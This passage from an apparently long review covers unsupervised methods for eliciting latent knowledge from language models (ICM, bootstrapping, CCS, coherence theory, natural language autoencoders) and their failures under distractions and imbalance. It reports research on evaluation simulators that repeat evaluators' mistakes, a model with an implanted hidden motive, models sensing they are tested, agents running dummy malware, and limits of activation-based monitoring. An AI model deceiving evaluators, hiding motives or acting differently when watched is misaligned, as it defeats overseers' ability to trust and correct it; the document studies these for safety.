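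A third reward model, the production-grade one for Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants' responses to the prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. No human evaluators compared the two. The assistants' average scores were about the same, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

A direct test of the reward models favoured human labels more clearly. With 5,000 examples, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two hard test sets, the model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were near chance. ICM did better when human labels were scarce, with 5,000 of its labels beating 512 human ones by 6%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead even when the number of labels was equal. An earlier account of the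 work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, likewise reports that an ICM-trained assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. In these experiments, good human labels became more useful as the model got stronger, which is the opposite of what one would hope for from a method meant to replace them. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to win once models are far better than people at the tasks.

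### What makes the labels work?

Wen and colleagues tested whether the models simply tolerate some wrong labels. They compared ICM's labels with sets that were exactly as accurate but had their errors scattered at random, and the sets with random errors did substantially worse as examples in the prompt. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, even where the labels are wrong. If so, a mistake that follows a pattern would also be easy for the model to learn.

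Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran the same check on matters of opinion. They named a group, such as US Republicans, and used ICM to label how its members would answer survey questions. With those labels in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the answers to new questions from one US survey with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% using gold labels from the survey. When the prompt instead contained labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors, accuracy was about eight points lower. This is a success for ICM, but it also bears on whose beliefs such methods find. Mutual predictability works as well for the opinions of Republicans as for the answers to maths problems, so it isn't enough to show that a label is true.

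The starting labels did not matter much. When all eight were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model fell only moderately, because the search can go back and correct them. Removing the consistency rule also made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, but on Alpaca, without the rule, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model had to pick the better poem without any hint about the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. A preference for sun poems is a coherent pattern, but it isn't part of the model's idea of a good poem, so nothing guided the search toward it.

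People therefore still have to say what they want by writing the task description and the consistency rule. For an assistant, the description could be a constitution (a written list of principles), and ICM would label which response follows each principle better. Wen and colleagues think people should also check that the model has understood the description as intended. This brings back some of the original difficulty, because people would have to recognise a misunderstanding on questions they can't answer themselves.

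### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produced its results. Fabien Roger was an author of both this paper and the ICM paper. The researchers used the same four datasets and measured how much of the gap between an unaided model and one with gold labels each method closed. If the unaided model scores 50% and gold labels bring it to 70%, a method that reaches 68% has closed 90% of the gap.

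The simplest method was to put two examples with random labels in the prompt. On the three main datasets, this closed 53–93% of the gap to many-shot prompting with gold labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with gold labels. Randomly labeled examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, but they carry no information about which answers are right. On GSM8K, accuracy reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with gold labels.

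Bootstrapping closes more of the gap. The model labels some examples zero-shot, then uses them in an 8-shot prompt to label new examples, which go into a longer prompt. Each round gives the next one better examples. Shrivastava and colleagues also applied the consistency rule after every round, so that among conflicting answers to a question, only the one in which the model is most confident can count as true. This combination closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. Using only the most confident labels in each round added little.

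So ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping picks each label in light of other labels and so tends to raise it indirectly. For this reason, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats ICM and bootstrapping as closely related. The variant of ICM used for the Claude assistant is very similar to bootstrapping. It relabels examples repeatedly and applies a consistency rule, but it doesn't accept or reject labels according to the score. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a probe based on mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS.

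These results are for training sets of about 2,000 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and with about 30,000 examples, training on gold labels gained roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once and keeping the labels fixed avoided the collapse, but the extra data brought no benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a large training run with gold labels teaches the model new things, while the unsupervised methods can only bring out what it already knows. They did not test ICM at this size. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its own confidence, where performance improves at first and then collapses once training goes beyond what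 the model knows.

### Trouble with reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to rerun ICM, using the published code and settings that Wen's team confirmed were correct. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires gold labels. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team about similar problems.

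ICM has worked for some other groups. Mahbub and colleagues got it to run on six models, perhaps partly because they kept the best-scoring of several searches from different starting points. But ICM's labels made the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, worse than zero-shot on three of four datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, used ICM to label moral judgments. On everyday norms, the labels from all four models tested matched crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time. ICM helped much less with utilitarian comparisons, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 52% to 60%.

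The original TruthfulQA result has a more specific problem. According to Wen and colleagues, the consistency rule was that two different answers can't both be true. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule instead grouped the answers to each question by their gold labels and required the model to give every answer in a group the same label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the answers "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" are all in the false group. A model that confidently labels "London" false then gets the other two right, even if it couldn't have judged them separately. Removing the gold labels from the file wouldn't prevent this if the groups stayed in. The 90.9% may therefore be too high, and so may the TruthfulQA scores of the simpler methods, which used the same groups for comparison.

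A flaw in the prompt lowered the models' accuracy instead. The prompt ended with a space, which makes Llama models tend to predict a number rather than a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and few-shot accuracy with random labels somewhat more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with the roughly 65% Wen's team had reported. The prompt may explain part of the difference. At 75%, the unaided model is only about three points below one with gold labels, so it had most of its advantage over human annotators on this task before any elicitation.

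ICM also requires a lot of computation. Each step recomputes the probability of every label so far, so labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 131,000 for 512. With the 70-billion-parameter model, labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. When Anthropic tested unsupervised elicitation on harder datasets later in 2026, it used bootstrapping as a less computationally demanding substitute for ICM.

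## Do these methods hold up when something other than truth stands out?

ICM and bootstrapping favour answers that fit together, but false answers can fit together too. Qiu and colleagues have a theory of why coherent answers should tend to be true. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, meaning the probability that the pretrained model would give all of those answers together:

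χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term conditions an answer on the ones before it, whereas ICM's mutual predictability conditions it on all the others. Their example has two questions, which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries, with these joint probabilities:

| | Burgers: mayonnaise | Burgers: mustard | Burgers: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
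| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mustard is a more likely burger sauce than mayonnaise, because its column adds up to 0.35 and mayonnaise's to 0.3. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, and no other pair has more than 0.175, so that is the most coherent pair of answers. Considering questions together can therefore change the answer to one of them, which is how a coherence method could correct a model's mistakes.

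The argument that coherence favours truth relies on description length. Minus the coherence is roughly the number of bits it takes to write the answers down in a code built from the model's predictions. Few sets of answers have short descriptions, so if one of them agrees with some labelled examples, it is unlikely to be by luck. For N labelled examples drawn at random, Qiu and colleagues prove that the following holds for every set of answers at once, with probability 1 − δ:

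|overall accuracy − accuracy on the labelled examples| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, a set of answers with a coherence of −20 has an overall accuracy within 15 percentage points of its accuracy on the labelled examples. At a coherence of −100, the margin is 32 points. With no labelled examples, the formula gives no limit.

Their main theorem covers a method that chooses answers both for coherence and for agreement with the labels. It gives a lower limit on the method's worst-case accuracy, and this limit is highest when the model that measures coherence is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. The theorem doesn't directly cover ICM, which has no labels for its task. The researchers conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pretraining data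 can take the place of labels. They also warn that the method with the best worst-case limit may not be the best in practice.

The theory offers little protection against widespread false beliefs. A pretrained model approximates what people write, so if most documents on a subject repeat the same mistake and draw the same conclusions from it, the false answers will predict one another well. They could then have a higher joint probability than the true answers, and maximising coherence might overturn a correct answer the model would have given on its own. Qiu and colleagues address a similar objection about conspiracy theories, replying that such beliefs have low coherence because they contradict the pretraining data. This reply is more convincing for fringe beliefs than for common ones. They accept that it is an open question whether the pretraining data are enough to single out the right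 set of answers.

Their experiments offer some support for the theory. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to maths problems and convincing but wrong ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it considered each one separately. But when the researchers measured how much related solutions raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, though, so the measure might not detect errors that arise naturally. In another experiment, a search for coherent answers raised a small model's accuracy on 100 maths problems from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Individual runs peaked at an average of 46% about halfway through, so pushing for more coherence after that made the answers worse.

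### More realistic tests

Earlier tests used datasets in which truth was usually the most salient feature, right and wrong answers were equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lacked each of these properties. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, training a model on easy labelled questions in the hope that it would do well on hard ones. Their easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

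| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | No examples |
| Few-shot prompting with random labels | Hard questions with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Hard questions without labels |
| CCS and PCA probes | Hard questions without labels |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions with gold labels |
| Few-shot prompting or a probe with gold labels (ceilings) | Hard questions with gold labels |

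Instead of ICM, the researchers used bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model. The models were the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised probes had some help from gold labels, which the researchers used to choose the more favourable sign for each probe and the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems.

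### Salient distractions

In the first set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature. In one version, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In others, they added exclamation marks and other punctuation to the solution, or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

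The professor's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three features. The Alice experiments had shown the same weakness in CCS, but here it also affects prompting and easy-to-hard generalization. However, a professor's opinion is usually evidence, so part of the drop may come from reasonable trust in an expert.

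A dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact gave a clearer result. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. For prompts about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. For prompts about factual accuracy, the answers still matched the political labels better, except with some of the new ensemble methods. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of these statements are accurate. But a user who asked about accuracy would have received political classifications, with nothing to indicate that they weren't judgments of accuracy.

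The same kind of substitution occurred with comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

### Unbalanced data

Many uses of these methods involve looking for something rare. To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues collected sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the safe sequences, the agent tried to do its assigned task. In the malicious ones, it also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data.

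They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen safe sequence a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Imbalance could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the command sequences. On the smaller model, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

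The test may have been easier than it looks. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the commands in the malicious ones. A method could therefore have got some of its score by recognising the weaker model's style.

On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every solution in the training data was incorrect, but much worse when every solution was correct. This is surprising because both cases should hurt the methods for the same reason. If every solution is incorrect, every "True" half of a contrast pair is a false statement and every "False" half is a true one, so subtracting the mean of each group should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. Canavan and colleagues do not explain why the methods did much worse only when all the solutions were correct. Unfortunately,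 one would expect data in practice to be mostly correct or mostly safe.

### Questions without a factual answer

A good method should also give less confident answers to questions that the model can't settle. To test this, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value judgments something in between. With M for the maths scores and P for the political ones, they measured:

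relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of M − mean of P)²]

Relative confidence is 1 if the maths scores vary and every political claim gets exactly the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6, meaning its scores were about as confident on the political value judgments as on the maths.

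In one failure of a different kind, CCS separated the examples by whether they were about maths or politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such an abrupt difference within a dataset is unrealistic. This difference can't explain bootstrapping's overconfidence, since its scores for political claims were spread out like its scores for maths.

### Two attempted remedies

One remedy was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, for example by training a probe on the CCS loss for hard questions plus a supervised loss for easy ones. The unlabelled data should show which features are salient in the hard task, and the labels on the easy questions should rule out the irrelevant ones.

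The other was to combine many probes, in case at least one of the salient features was truth. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 random probes or principal components and weighted them in two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and flips any that disagrees with the existing group on more than half the examples. The second method gives more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on the easy labelled questions. With their settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. This resembles Burns's suggestion of listing a model's truth-like features.

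Unlike the other methods, ensembles of principal components did not favour political leaning over accuracy on the PolitiFact statements. But neither they nor cluster normalization worked reliably across the datasets. Cluster normalization had helped with random words, but it did not appreciably improve results when the distraction was the professor's opinion. The researchers also suggest rebalancing the training data with rough labels from zero-shot prompting, but note that those labels could also follow a distraction.

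The researchers could see these failures only because they had gold labels. Someone using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no labels to check against. The method might sort cases by some irrelevant feature and still give confident, consistent answers, so nobody would know until something went badly wrong. Success on an ordinary benchmark like GSM8K is weak evidence that a method will work on real data, which may lack the benchmark's convenient properties. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but they warn that real tasks may pose other difficulties.

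### What can feedback on answers guarantee?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what better feedback in training can achieve. It calls an answer honest if the AI system considers it the most probable one, and truthful if it is correct. When a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answer is also the truthful one, so rewarding correct answers seems like a good way to produce honesty.

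Developers can reward only what they judge to be correct. If a system can learn to predict the mistakes in their judgments, it will do best in training by repeating those mistakes, even when it knows the correct answer. The paper calls a system that does this an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues.

The impossibility theorem concerns the more favourable case in which every judgment in training is correct. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then earn the same reward, as the direct translator and the human simulator do on easy cases. If training does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally on the training data, it may produce the evaluation simulator, which will repeat any mistakes the evaluators would make on other questions.

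The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent in this way. Real training may favour one kind of system over another, and if it favoured honest ones, the theorem would not apply. Even under the assumption, the theorem shows only that honesty isn't certain, which is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper also assumes that developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. This makes the developers' task easier, because it rules out attacks that rely on physics no human understands.

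The theorem applies to training that depends only on a system's behaviour. It does not cover CCS, which reads activations and uses no feedback on answers. It also does not cover feedback based on a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. But a probe trained on easy labels still faces the same ambiguity.

### Turning activations into text

Probes only test for a feature that researchers have chosen to look for. Natural language autoencoders instead produce a written description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer V takes an activation h and writes a description, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training minimises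 the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This requires no labels for what an activation means. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions then typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

Several experiments suggest that the descriptions contain real information. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the rhyme. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions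 had referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not.

The method can also bring out information that a model doesn't express. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with a model trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor using the method found the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the data that had implanted it, compared with under 3% using other tools. The method's descriptions also indicated that Claude believed it was being tested on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model actually believed, but this measure tended to fall when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic.

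*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests latent knowledge more directly. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was asked to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 prompt wordings, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is evidence that the small model had knowledge it could not express. That knowledge was still well below the level of the best models of 2026, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either input.

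### Are the descriptions faithful?

The training objective requires only that the reconstructor can use the descriptions, not that they are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, another paper from 2026, notes that researchers nevertheless treat good reconstruction as a test of faithfulness. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment showing that this test can be misleading. The researchers started the training of an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with implausible statements instead of sensible guesses. The trained autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

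Even when descriptions are sensible, they may not let us tell a true claim from a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The right description matched better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. A person would be in a worse position than the reconstructor, which could compare its results with the real activation.

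Salience is a problem here too, because training rewards the verbalizer for describing whatever most helps to reconstruct the activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, even as reconstruction kept improving. They reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. But that model could check only claims about the text. Denamganaï points out that checking a description of what a model believes would already require a way to elicit its latent knowledge.
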